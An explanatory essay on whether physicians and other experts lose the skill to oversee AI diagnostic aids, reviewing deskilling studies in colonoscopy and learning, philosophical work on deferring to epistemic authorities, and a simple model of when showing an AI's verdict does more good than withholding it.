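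## Do experts who are given answers lose the ability to oversee the machine?

A physician can add aortic dissection to a machine's incomplete list of diagnoses only if she can still think of it herself. That takes practice, and a machine that supplies answers removes some of that practice. Researchers have begun to measure whether experts lose skill as a result. Most of the evidence on working experts comes from colonoscopy, and most of the evidence on learning comes from students and novices.

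### What it takes to catch an error

An expert's ability to oversee the machine depends on knowledge, habit and circumstances. The physician has to know enough to make her own diagnosis, and be in the habit of making one even when the machine has already given its own. She also needs the time to do so and the authority to act on the result. If she has 20 seconds for each case, or her hospital does not let her depart from the machine's advice, her knowledge will not protect her patients.

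Suppose a machine errs in 10% of cases and the physician catches 80% of its errors. The other 2% of cases go wrong. If she begins to defer to the machine and catches only 25% of its errors, 7.5% of cases go wrong, although she still signs every decision. To get back to 2% without any improvement in her checking, the developers would have to cut the machine's error rate from 10% to about 2.7%. (This leaves out correct answers that she wrongly overrules, which may become more common if she is more suspicious.)

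Her catch rate can fall this far without her forgetting any medicine. Suppose she works out 95% of cases herself, recognises 90% of the machine's errors in those cases, and gets the decision changed 94% of the time when she objects. Multiplying these gives a catch rate of about 80%. If she works out only 30% of cases herself and the other two rates stay the same, it drops to about 25%.

In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. This resembles a loss of the ability to oversee the machine, though the readers had not lost any knowledge between the two readings.

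### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated work because they considered human operators unreliable, then left those operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Taking over requires skills that people keep by doing the job, which the machine now does. The machine is also most likely to fail in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than before and has had less practice.

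The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors have never done so. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on human training.

She also saw a limit to what training can achieve. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person can, the person cannot check the decision by repeating the work and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For a physician using a very capable AI, this may be a bigger obstacle than lack of practice.

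Bainbridge's argument covers both losing a skill and never acquiring it. An experienced physician who stops comparing pulses may need only a reminder to start again, but a trainee who has always read the machine's diagnosis first may never have learned to compare them. A trainee can also learn the machine's mistakes. If it rules out dissection whenever a chest X-ray is normal, she may come to believe that a normal X-ray is enough to rule it out.

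Oversight suffers particularly when experts learn the machine's mistakes. Suppose the physician and the machine are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, but that rises to 10% if she learned from the machine and errs on the same patients. Her review then adds nothing, yet she would score 90% either way on a test of her overall accuracy.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

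During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. AI systems help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

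*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics switched the system on for some days and off for others. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-off days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets of examinations. They had an average of nearly 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

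Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change, but they are rare enough that the study could have missed a substantial decline.

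However, the clinics' workload changed at almost the same time as the technology. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried.

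Budzyń and colleagues could not check whether the doctors were hurrying, because they had no record of how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera, which is when doctors look for growths. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap and thinks the adjustments probably did not remove every difference between the patients. Chance may also have contributed. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as often happens when a high result is partly luck.

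The results from AI-on days are also hard to interpret. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. Yet in randomised trials, AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain the result, but only if the doctors had become so much worse at searching that AI could not make up for it.

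In a published reply with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may redirect their skill when a machine takes over part of a task. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths might watch each frame less closely and work harder to bring the whole bowel lining into view. That could be a sensible division of labour, because the AI cannot mark a growth that never appears on the screen. But it becomes unsafe if the AI fails and nobody has kept the skill to replace it. They give no evidence that the Polish doctors redirected their attention this way.

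A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
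|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The experienced doctors' final rate could be as low as about 23% within the margin of error, so a decline almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had also been in the study an average of 17 months longer than in the first, and ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from the AI.

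Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors they tested no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If both results are right, AI may make doctors less watchful during the period when they use it, without destroying their skill. This is only partly reassuring, because that is also when they have to oversee it.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes another study that found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. According to the editorial, the research team included developers of the AI system.

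Sánchez considers the Polish result a signal that needs confirmation. That seems fair, given the screening suspension and the two studies that found no decline. Budzyń and colleagues also call their work hypothesis-generating and want randomised trials.

### Learning with the answer on the screen

There is stronger evidence that ready answers can stop people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they were much like a physician learning a new treatment. A randomly chosen half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

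Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill people need most to check AI-written code. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of everyone's screen and identified six ways of using the assistant.

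| Use of the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it do the tasks | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more as they went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then worked to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

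The people with the highest scores had received complete answers, and what they did next seems to have mattered more than whether the AI withheld anything. But each row averaged only about four people, and they chose how to work, so the highest scorers may just have been the keenest learners.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested a way to make people try to understand the AI's answer, rather than leaving that optional. In the experiment, 78 novice programmers built an application by hand, with unrestricted AI, or with AI behind an "explanation gate" that stopped them from adding the AI's code until they had explained why it worked. A second model graded each explanation from 1 to 5 and asked guiding questions if the grade was below 3.

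The two AI groups built equally good applications, and both did better than the group without AI. The researcher then switched the AI off and gave participants 30 minutes to repair a version with a planted fault. Of those who had used unrestricted AI, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had worked behind the gate. People behind the gate still got the answer, but they had to do some of the reasoning before they could use it.

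Hints are another way to leave some of the reasoning to the learner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no clear loss on the exam, but no gain either. Hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding to what the students learned.

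Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect after a single session of about 15 minutes. In their second experiment, 585 adults recruited online solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had had access to it got 71% of the last three problems right, while those who had worked alone throughout got 77% right.

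Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions, so the AI probably made them less willing to try. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers scored 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, but they chose how to use the AI, so differences between the people may explain the gap. Their pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist, and far less than a physician treating a patient.

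Results elsewhere are mixed. Fan describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In another trial, 329 students revised their work far more often after specific advice than after prompts to reflect, perhaps because beginners did not know how to act on the prompts. In a third, with a design resembling critiquing, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation.

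### Trainee doctors

Medicine has little evidence of this kind. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies but could not combine their results, because many were exploratory and few measured learning in comparable ways.

In colonoscopy, AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors trained with AI and three trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, perhaps because the AI's frequent alerts had taught them to look carefully.

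This comparison includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference. The researchers also did not assign the training at random. Still, a box on the screen could plausibly teach more than a block of finished code, because the trainee sees the growth inside the box at once and a laboratory later confirms whether it was an adenoma. This gives her repeated practice at recognising adenomas.

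Doctors might learn bad habits from the same boxes. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter printed alongside the reply to Budzyń, cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on and more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp. They worry that trainees will learn to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. They are particularly concerned about serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer and which AI may be less helpful in finding. Orzeszko's AI-trained doctors found these lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the other doctors. This counts against the worry, but the evidence comes from only six doctors.

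### Does a framework keep an expert in practice?

None of these studies gave established experts frameworks or verdicts over a long period and then tested them without the machine. The idea that frameworks preserve expert skill is therefore a prediction, based on school students who got hints and on lay people who, in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, learned more from an explanation without a recommendation. Those people were acquiring knowledge, whereas experts need to keep using knowledge they already have. Experts may become less attentive long before they lose that knowledge.

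The prediction is reasonable, because people usually keep the skills they use, but a framework also does some of the expert's work. If an assistant always moves the nurse's note to the top of the screen, the physician may stop reading the other notes. If it always lists the possible diagnoses, she practices choosing between them but not coming up with them. She loses the least practice if the assistant criticizes her own diagnosis, because she has to do every step before it responds.

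In the colonoscopy studies, the AI drew a box and left the doctor to decide whether it contained a growth worth removing. That is closer to pointing out a relevant fact than to giving a diagnosis. If the decline in Poland was real, this kind of help was enough to make doctors worse at finding growths on their own, and a framework that picks out the evidence for experts could have a similar effect.

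### Keeping the skill without hiding the answer

The simplest remedy is regular work with the AI switched off, which both letters about the Polish study recommend. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem at airlines, where heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

Yet the Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI. If their skill really declined, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. They may have needed feedback as well, since a doctor who misses a growth while working without AI usually never finds out. A clinic could run the AI out of the doctor's sight and then, before the examination ends, show the doctor what it marked, which would also protect the patient. None of these studies tried this approach.

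Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. A single average can hide a decline in the doctors' own ability if their results with AI improve. Sánchez suggests tracking how often clinicians override the machine. But a low override rate could mean that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking it, so a hospital would need other evidence to tell which.

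Planted errors provide that evidence. A hospital can take old cases with known outcomes, attach wrong verdicts to some of them and count how many of those verdicts its physicians reject. Even ten planted errors can reveal a serious problem. A physician who catches 80% of errors has a 97% chance of catching at least six of the ten, while one who catches 25% has only a 2% chance. The machine would take about 100 cases to make ten errors of its own if it were wrong 10% of the time and about 1,000 if it were wrong 1% of the time, and some of those errors might never be discovered.

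Planted errors might also keep physicians alert, because they would find mistakes more often when they check. The test should include plenty of correct verdicts, or physicians could pass by rejecting everything. It should also include errors of omission, such as a scan with a tumour that the machine failed to mark. Physicians will probably be more careful if they know which cases are tests. For more realistic results, the hospital should mix old scans into an ordinary day's reading and reveal each one as soon as the physician has answered.

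## Does respect for an expert's judgement require withholding the answer?

The risk of losing skill is a practical reason to withhold a machine's answer. Some people also feel that a skilled professional deserves the chance to reach her own conclusion, even if a verdict wouldn't harm her skills. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about testimony, their term for telling people things, which is how much of her own thinking a person should set aside when someone who knows better tells her the answer.

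### Letting an authority's belief replace your reasons

In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people should sometimes set aside their own reasons for a belief. When they recognise someone as an authority on a subject, the fact that the authority believes something gives them a reason to believe it too. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, this reason replaces their other reasons and is "not simply added to them". Zagzebski calls this preemption and models it on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. On her account, if the authority had believed the opposite, people would have had an equally good reason to believe that.

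Zagzebski compares believing an authority to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she doesn't weigh these things before she brakes. A person's trust in an authority is reasonable if she has carefully judged that she will do better by believing the authority than by working out the answer herself.

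The main argument for preemption concerns accuracy. Suppose a doctor is wrong more often than a certain specialist, and she forms her own view of each case before giving the specialist's view some extra weight. Raz reasons that she will be wrong as often as the specialist when she sides with the specialist, and at her own, higher rate when her own view wins. She would therefore do best to adopt the specialist's view every time.

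Zagzebski also describes experiments in which a green light comes on 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green in about three quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time on average (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### Treating an expert as an adviser

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's word is always evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows, even if it is sometimes strong enough to settle the matter. Jurors treat experts this way when they hear experts from both sides in a trial.

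She argues that preemption cannot deal with absurd instructions. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and replies that the patient can stop regarding that physician as an authority. But the instruction seems absurd only because of what else the patient knows about pills, so the patient must have been weighing it against that knowledge. Preemption also doesn't make clear what to do when two authorities disagree. And people who have relied on an authority for years without gathering their own evidence will have little to base their beliefs on if they lose faith in it.

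*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds preemption especially problematic when the person and the authority already agree. Under preemption, a doctor with good reasons for a diagnosis would have to replace them with the mere fact that a specialist agrees.

Lackey thinks the accuracy argument fails too. A person could match the authority's record without discarding her other reasons if she always gave the authority's word more weight than all of them combined. She could beat that record by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong.

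Lackey has shown that constant deference is not the best possible policy, but whether a particular expert can do better depends on how well she recognises the machine's mistakes. Suppose an AI assistant is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor overrules it in 20, including eight of its ten errors. If she is right in those eight cases and wrong in the other 12, she makes 14 errors, including the two she failed to catch, instead of the ten she would have made by always following the assistant. Overruling it improves her record only if she is right more than half the time when she does so.

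*Preemptive Authority* defends Zagzebski's view by pointing out that some expert judgements are true even though they seem outrageous to lay people, so seeming outrageous is not enough reason to reject a judgement. This defence is weaker for professionals, because a cardiologist's surprise at a diagnosis of heart disease is much better evidence of a mistake than a patient's surprise.

### Deferring to a machine

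Zagzebski and Lackey wrote about human authorities, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Rico Hauswald's argument that it can in a functional sense, because people know less than the system, cannot see how it reaches its answers, and defer to it much as they do to human authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise or that people have a duty to rely on them because they are accurate. But the accuracy argument requires only a reliable source, and the rats do well by relying on the green light's pattern even though the light has no expertise.

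Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers preemption more dangerous with machines than with people. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output also gives up her reasons and gets none in return. Lange would have users defer to a proven system by default, but reconsider in four circumstances:

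1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system probably did not consider.

When none of these exceptions applies, Lange's user does much the same as Zagzebski's. But she needs information about the system to recognise the exceptions. For example, she cannot apply the fourth condition unless she knows what the system took into account. Lange's view therefore allows a machine to give a verdict, but the verdict should come with some of what a framework contains.

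Lange also expects this approach to preserve experts' skills, because they would have to keep looking for exceptions. That seems optimistic, since people who use a reliable machine often stop looking, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator study did.

### True belief without understanding

Someone who defers may end up with a true belief and no idea why it is true. Alison Hills made this argument about morality in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) restates it with the example of a person who asks a friend whether it is acceptable to eat meat and trusts the answer. If the friend is right, the person may gain knowledge. But when she acts on it, she does the right thing because her friend said so, not for the reasons that make it right.

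Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Her list concerns moral claims, but it also fits medical ones. Suppose a patient needs a lower dose of a drug because her kidneys clear it slowly. A doctor who understands why can do the following:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of the lower dose.
2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Conclude from the kidney results that the dose should be lower.
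4. Draw the right conclusion about a similar patient with different results.
5. Give the right reason when she knows only that the dose should be lower.
6. Do the same for the similar patient.

People usually acquire these abilities through practice, so an adviser cannot teach them in a sentence. A framework gives the doctor practice at forward reasoning. A bare verdict also gives her a chance to practise reasoning back from a conclusion to what would explain it, if she stops to do so.

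Hills does not object to trusting people about non-moral facts, such as whether animals can suffer, so her argument does not imply that a doctor must work out every diagnosis herself. It applies more directly to the value judgements within a medical decision, such as how much pain a few more months of life are worth. A machine's treatment recommendation usually depends on such a judgement, and a doctor who follows the recommendation may adopt the judgement without noticing.

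Even on moral questions, Hills accepts that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that testimony gives knowledge at best, but finds no reason to think that people would understand more if they ignored it. A doctor who hears the answer can still ask why. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's list is too narrow because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. If that is also true of medicine, a doctor needs to see patients as well as read advice, whether it gives a framework or a verdict.

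### Answering to a patient or a court

Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose patient Derek has severe abdominal pain. A very competent colleague, Nancy, reviews his scans on Matilda's day off, but has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek that he has it. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know this, but thinks she is not entitled to assert it flatly, because an expert who does so must be able to answer questions and challenges.

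A doctor who gets a bare verdict from a machine is in the same position as Matilda, who was told Nancy's diagnosis without the scan results or Nancy's reasons. Nancy did nothing wrong by revealing the diagnosis, but Matilda needed the rest as well. The case therefore supports giving experts more material, not hiding the conclusion from them.

Preemption therefore suits Derek better than Matilda. He can reasonably let an oncologist's judgement replace his own, but she cannot explain her judgement to him by citing someone else's certainty. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have a duty, other things being equal, to follow an AI system that is more accurate and knowledgeable than they are. But they add that if nobody can explain how the system reaches its answers, doctors cannot share the reasons with patients and help them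 make an informed choice.

One reply is that doctors already rely on blood tests whose chemistry they cannot explain. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) holds that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. "This system is right 99 times in 100 for patients like you" is a real justification, but an incomplete one, because it would be the same for every such patient. If Derek asks why he should have surgery instead of chemotherapy, Matilda has to talk about his own cancer.

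Courts make a related distinction. In the United States, expert witnesses may rely on other people's statements to form an opinion, but may not merely repeat them. A doctor defending her own treatment is in a different legal position, but she too would have a stronger defence if she could explain why the machine's advice suited this patient. Hills's first two abilities, following an explanation and putting it in one's own words, would do much to help her explain this, and she could acquire them from a verdict with good reasons.

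### Three meanings of epistemic autonomy

People who say that an adviser should respect an expert's epistemic autonomy may have any of three things in mind.

People who think respect requires withholding the answer may mean that experts should be independent of others. Nguyen, in *Expertise and the Fragmentation of Intellectual Autonomy*, calls complete independence a "pipe dream" in a world with so many fields of expertise. In their October 2026 book, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy go further and argue that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. Independence is also a poor argument for giving frameworks instead of verdicts, because a doctor who reads a machine's list of diagnoses has also had help. If she valued independence above all, she would switch the assistant off, or at least make her own diagnosis first.

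Autonomy can also mean understanding one's own reasons, which Nguyen calls direct autonomy. He cites Philip Nickel's point that people who understand their reasons can adapt when circumstances change. A doctor who knows only that a patient should get a certain drug may not know whether to stop it when the patient's kidneys begin to fail. This kind of autonomy favours frameworks, because an expert who has worked from the evidence to the conclusion knows what the conclusion depends on. A verdict with reasons can give an expert some of the same understanding, but the expert can accept it without reading the reasons.

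The third meaning is control over whom one relies on. Nguyen trusts his accountant because the accountant does not think as he does. Such trust is not servile if a person has her own grounds for it. She might use what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a sign of success that an outsider can recognise. For example, most people cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. An AI adviser's record on cases with known outcomes could be another such test.

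Suppose a doctor has studied an AI assistant's track record and asks it for a diagnosis so that she can spend more time with another patient. She has decided where to direct her effort and whom to trust with the rest. If the assistant replies with a set of questions, it overrides her decision. Respect for this kind of autonomy favours giving her a verdict, but not showing verdicts to experts who have not asked for them, especially if their hospital chose the system and they know nothing about its record.

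Nguyen thinks these kinds of autonomy often conflict, so people sometimes have to choose. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a collection of features that come in degrees, including figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason. On their account, the doctor who delegates a diagnosis has less of the first but may have plenty of the second. A designer who wants to "respect autonomy" still has to decide which feature matters more in that case.

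### The case against withholding

Paternalism means restricting a person's choices for her own good. If a competent doctor asks what a machine has concluded, withholding the answer because the designer has decided she would benefit from more thinking is paternalistic. The designer may also misjudge what she needs. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), expert workers wanted brief signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement, and detailed explanations could get in their way. Trainees needed more guidance. Even *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), which argues that AI should support people's ability to think, leaves open how much "friction" is best and when designers may impose it.

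A defender of withholding could answer that the patient's welfare is at stake as well as the doctor's. A rule that two nurses must check every transfusion restricts the nurses, but it isn't paternalistic towards them, because its purpose is to protect the patient. This is a good answer, but it makes patient welfare the reason for withholding, instead of respect for the doctor's judgement. It therefore needs evidence that patients do better when doctors don't see the verdict, and the trials give only mixed support for that.

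Withholding an answer can also be dishonest. If an assistant's calculations strongly favour one diagnosis and it tells a doctor who asks that it has no view, it misleads her, though it would deceive nobody by simply not volunteering a conclusion. Whether a machine can have views is debatable, and a language model may not have produced a conclusion until someone requests one, but the doctor cares about whether the system could give her a useful answer. Prudence, Miller's imaginary adviser who never tells people what to do, would have to admit that she was declining to answer rather than pretend she had no answer.

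A more serious objection is that a framework can steer an expert without her noticing. A doctor can compare a stated conclusion with her own, and her hospital can check it against what happened to the patient. The choice of criteria is harder to contest. Suppose an assistant compares two cancer treatments, without recommending either, in a table with five rows: survival, days in hospital, clinic visits, injections and travel time. The first treatment is better on survival, and the second is better on the other four. Every entry is correct, but four of the rows measure inconvenience, so a doctor who glances at the table sees the second treatment ahead by four to one.

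If the assistant had recommended the second treatment, she would probably have asked why, but the table gives her no obvious claim to question. This effect can be unintentional. Displays can influence professionals without recommending anything, as when red highlights distracted the pilots. A verdict can rest on the same badly chosen criteria, but it at least shows the conclusion they lead to.

### What a candid framework includes

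Defenders of frameworks can answer much of this criticism if the assistant shows the evidence first, discloses that a conclusion is available, and gives it on request. This hardly restricts an expert, who can see the conclusion with one click. Experts who click every time have chosen to delegate, and a hospital that wants to stop them needs a reason based on safety.

Disclosing that the assistant has reached a conclusion can reveal what the conclusion is. If only two diagnoses are plausible and the assistant says it has reached a conclusion only when it disagrees with the doctor, she will know which diagnosis it favours. The assistant can avoid this by displaying the same notice in every case.

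To reduce covert steering, the assistant should also say what the framework leaves out. It could list the records it searched, explain how it chose the criteria, and name the options it dropped. The treatment table could come with a note that four of its rows concern convenience and that it does not cover pain or cost. No system can list everything it has overlooked, and few doctors will read a long disclaimer, so giving the conclusion on request helps here too. If it surprises the doctor, she has a reason to look for a criterion that the table omitted or counted several times.

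### Testing the positions on the chest-pain case

Suppose the physician has felt the weak pulse in the man's left wrist. The assistant displays "Acute coronary syndrome" and a 10% probability of aortic dissection. If she regards the assistant as an authority in Zagzebski's sense, its answer replaces the pulse as a reason, and she gives the antiplatelet drugs. Zagzebski could reply that the assistant has no authority over this case if it never received the nurse's note. But the physician has to keep thinking about the pulse to wonder whether the assistant received the note.

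If she follows Lackey, she combines the assistant's answer with the pulse. If the assistant did not know about the pulse, she should multiply its odds of 1 to 9 by the pulse's likelihood ratio of 5.7, which raises the probability of a dissection to about 39%. If it had already allowed for the pulse, the probability is still 10%, and multiplying would count the same evidence twice. She cannot tell from the answer alone which is right, so she can treat the assistant as an adviser only if she also knows what evidence it used.

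Now suppose the assistant displays "Aortic dissection" with no reasons, and she orders the scan and withholds the drugs. The decision may save the man's life, but on Hills's account she may not understand why it was right. She could struggle to explain to his family why she withheld the standard treatment. She might also miss a dissection in the next patient, who has back pain and equal pulses.

None of these positions gives the assistant a reason to refuse if she asks what it thinks is wrong with the man. Even Hills, who is the most doubtful about deference, approves of taking advice and talking a problem through. The assistant should answer her and tell her whether it had read the nurse's note.

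## When does withholding the answer do more harm than good?

Even an assistant that gives its conclusion on request has to show something by default. Leaving the conclusion out protects the expert from the assistant's errors but also deprives her of its correct answers. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how often the assistant is right.

### A simple model

Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases in which its verdict is right. Let *a* be the expert's chance of ending up right after a right verdict, *b* her chance after a wrong one, and *c* her accuracy when she gets a framework instead. With verdicts, her accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. This is higher than *c* when

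*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.80. The threshold is then 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. If the machine is right 90% of the time, she gets 87.5% of cases right with verdicts and 80% with frameworks, so withholding the verdict adds 7.5 errors in every 100 cases. If the machine is right 70% of the time, showing the verdict adds the same number.

Now take an expert who resists bad advice better, with *b* = 0.45. The threshold falls to 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. (The two values of *b* are close to those of the least and most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography study. The values of *a* and *c* are invented.)

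In this model, a framework helps mainly by protecting the reader from wrong verdicts, so a junior reader who follows nearly all of them has more to gain from it than an expert who already resists them. This is surprising because people usually defend frameworks as the right help for strong experts.

The comparison gives both experts the same accuracy with a framework, but the stronger one would probably do better with a framework too. If she got 85% of cases right with one, her threshold would return to 80%, and if she got 90% right, it would be 90%. So a hospital can't set her threshold based only on how well she resists bad advice.

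The model also treats *a*, *b* and *c* as fixed, although all three may change with the machine. A more accurate machine would probably supply better lists and evidence, which would raise *c*. People may also stop checking a machine that is rarely wrong, which would lower *b*. If the first expert stopped catching any errors, her threshold would rise from 80% to about 84%. Even complete deference would therefore not justify withholding the verdicts of a machine that is right 95% of the time, as long as all errors are equally bad.

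### Costly errors and shared errors

They rarely are. Missing a torn aorta is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Suppose the errors that a wrong verdict leads to are *k* times as costly as other errors. Verdicts then do less harm than frameworks when

*p* > [*k*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *c*)] / [*k*(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*)].

If an assistant's typical mistake is to overlook dissections, *k* might be 5, which raises the threshold from 80% to 96% with the first expert's numbers. If its typical mistake is a false alarm, *k* could be one half, and the threshold would fall to 57%, so an overcautious assistant can be worth hearing even when it is often wrong.

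A hospital can't rely on accuracy scores alone to judge whether an AI adviser is safe. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes NOHARM, a benchmark in which 31 language models gave advice on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had asked specialists about. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety was only moderately related to their scores on tests of medical knowledge.

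A machine can also repeat the same mistake at every hospital that uses it. If 100 hospitals each admit one patient with the same unusual condition, and their physicians work from frameworks and each have a 20% chance of error, about 20 patients get the wrong diagnosis. If all 100 hospitals instead display verdicts from one machine, which has a 10% chance of misjudging this condition, about five patients get the wrong diagnosis when the machine is right and about 80 when it is wrong. The average falls from 20 wrong diagnoses to 12.5, but there is a 10% chance of about 80.

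Such an error may also last longer, because a physician who asks a colleague elsewhere for a second opinion may get the same machine's opinion again. But once someone finds the error, the developer can correct it everywhere at once, whereas nobody can correct the habits of 100 physicians at once. Shared errors are therefore a stronger argument for monitoring results than for hiding verdicts, especially since a framework from the same machine could omit the same condition in every hospital.

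### Physicians and the models they use

In late 2023, GPT-4 outscored physicians on some written cases, yet physicians who could use it gained almost nothing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 US physicians on the cases that Everett's team later reused. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

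Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt, while the physicians wrote whatever prompts they liked. The physicians may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. As Sánchez points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. The design of the help probably explains part of the gap, since physicians in Everett's later trial scored over 80% on the same cases with a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration.

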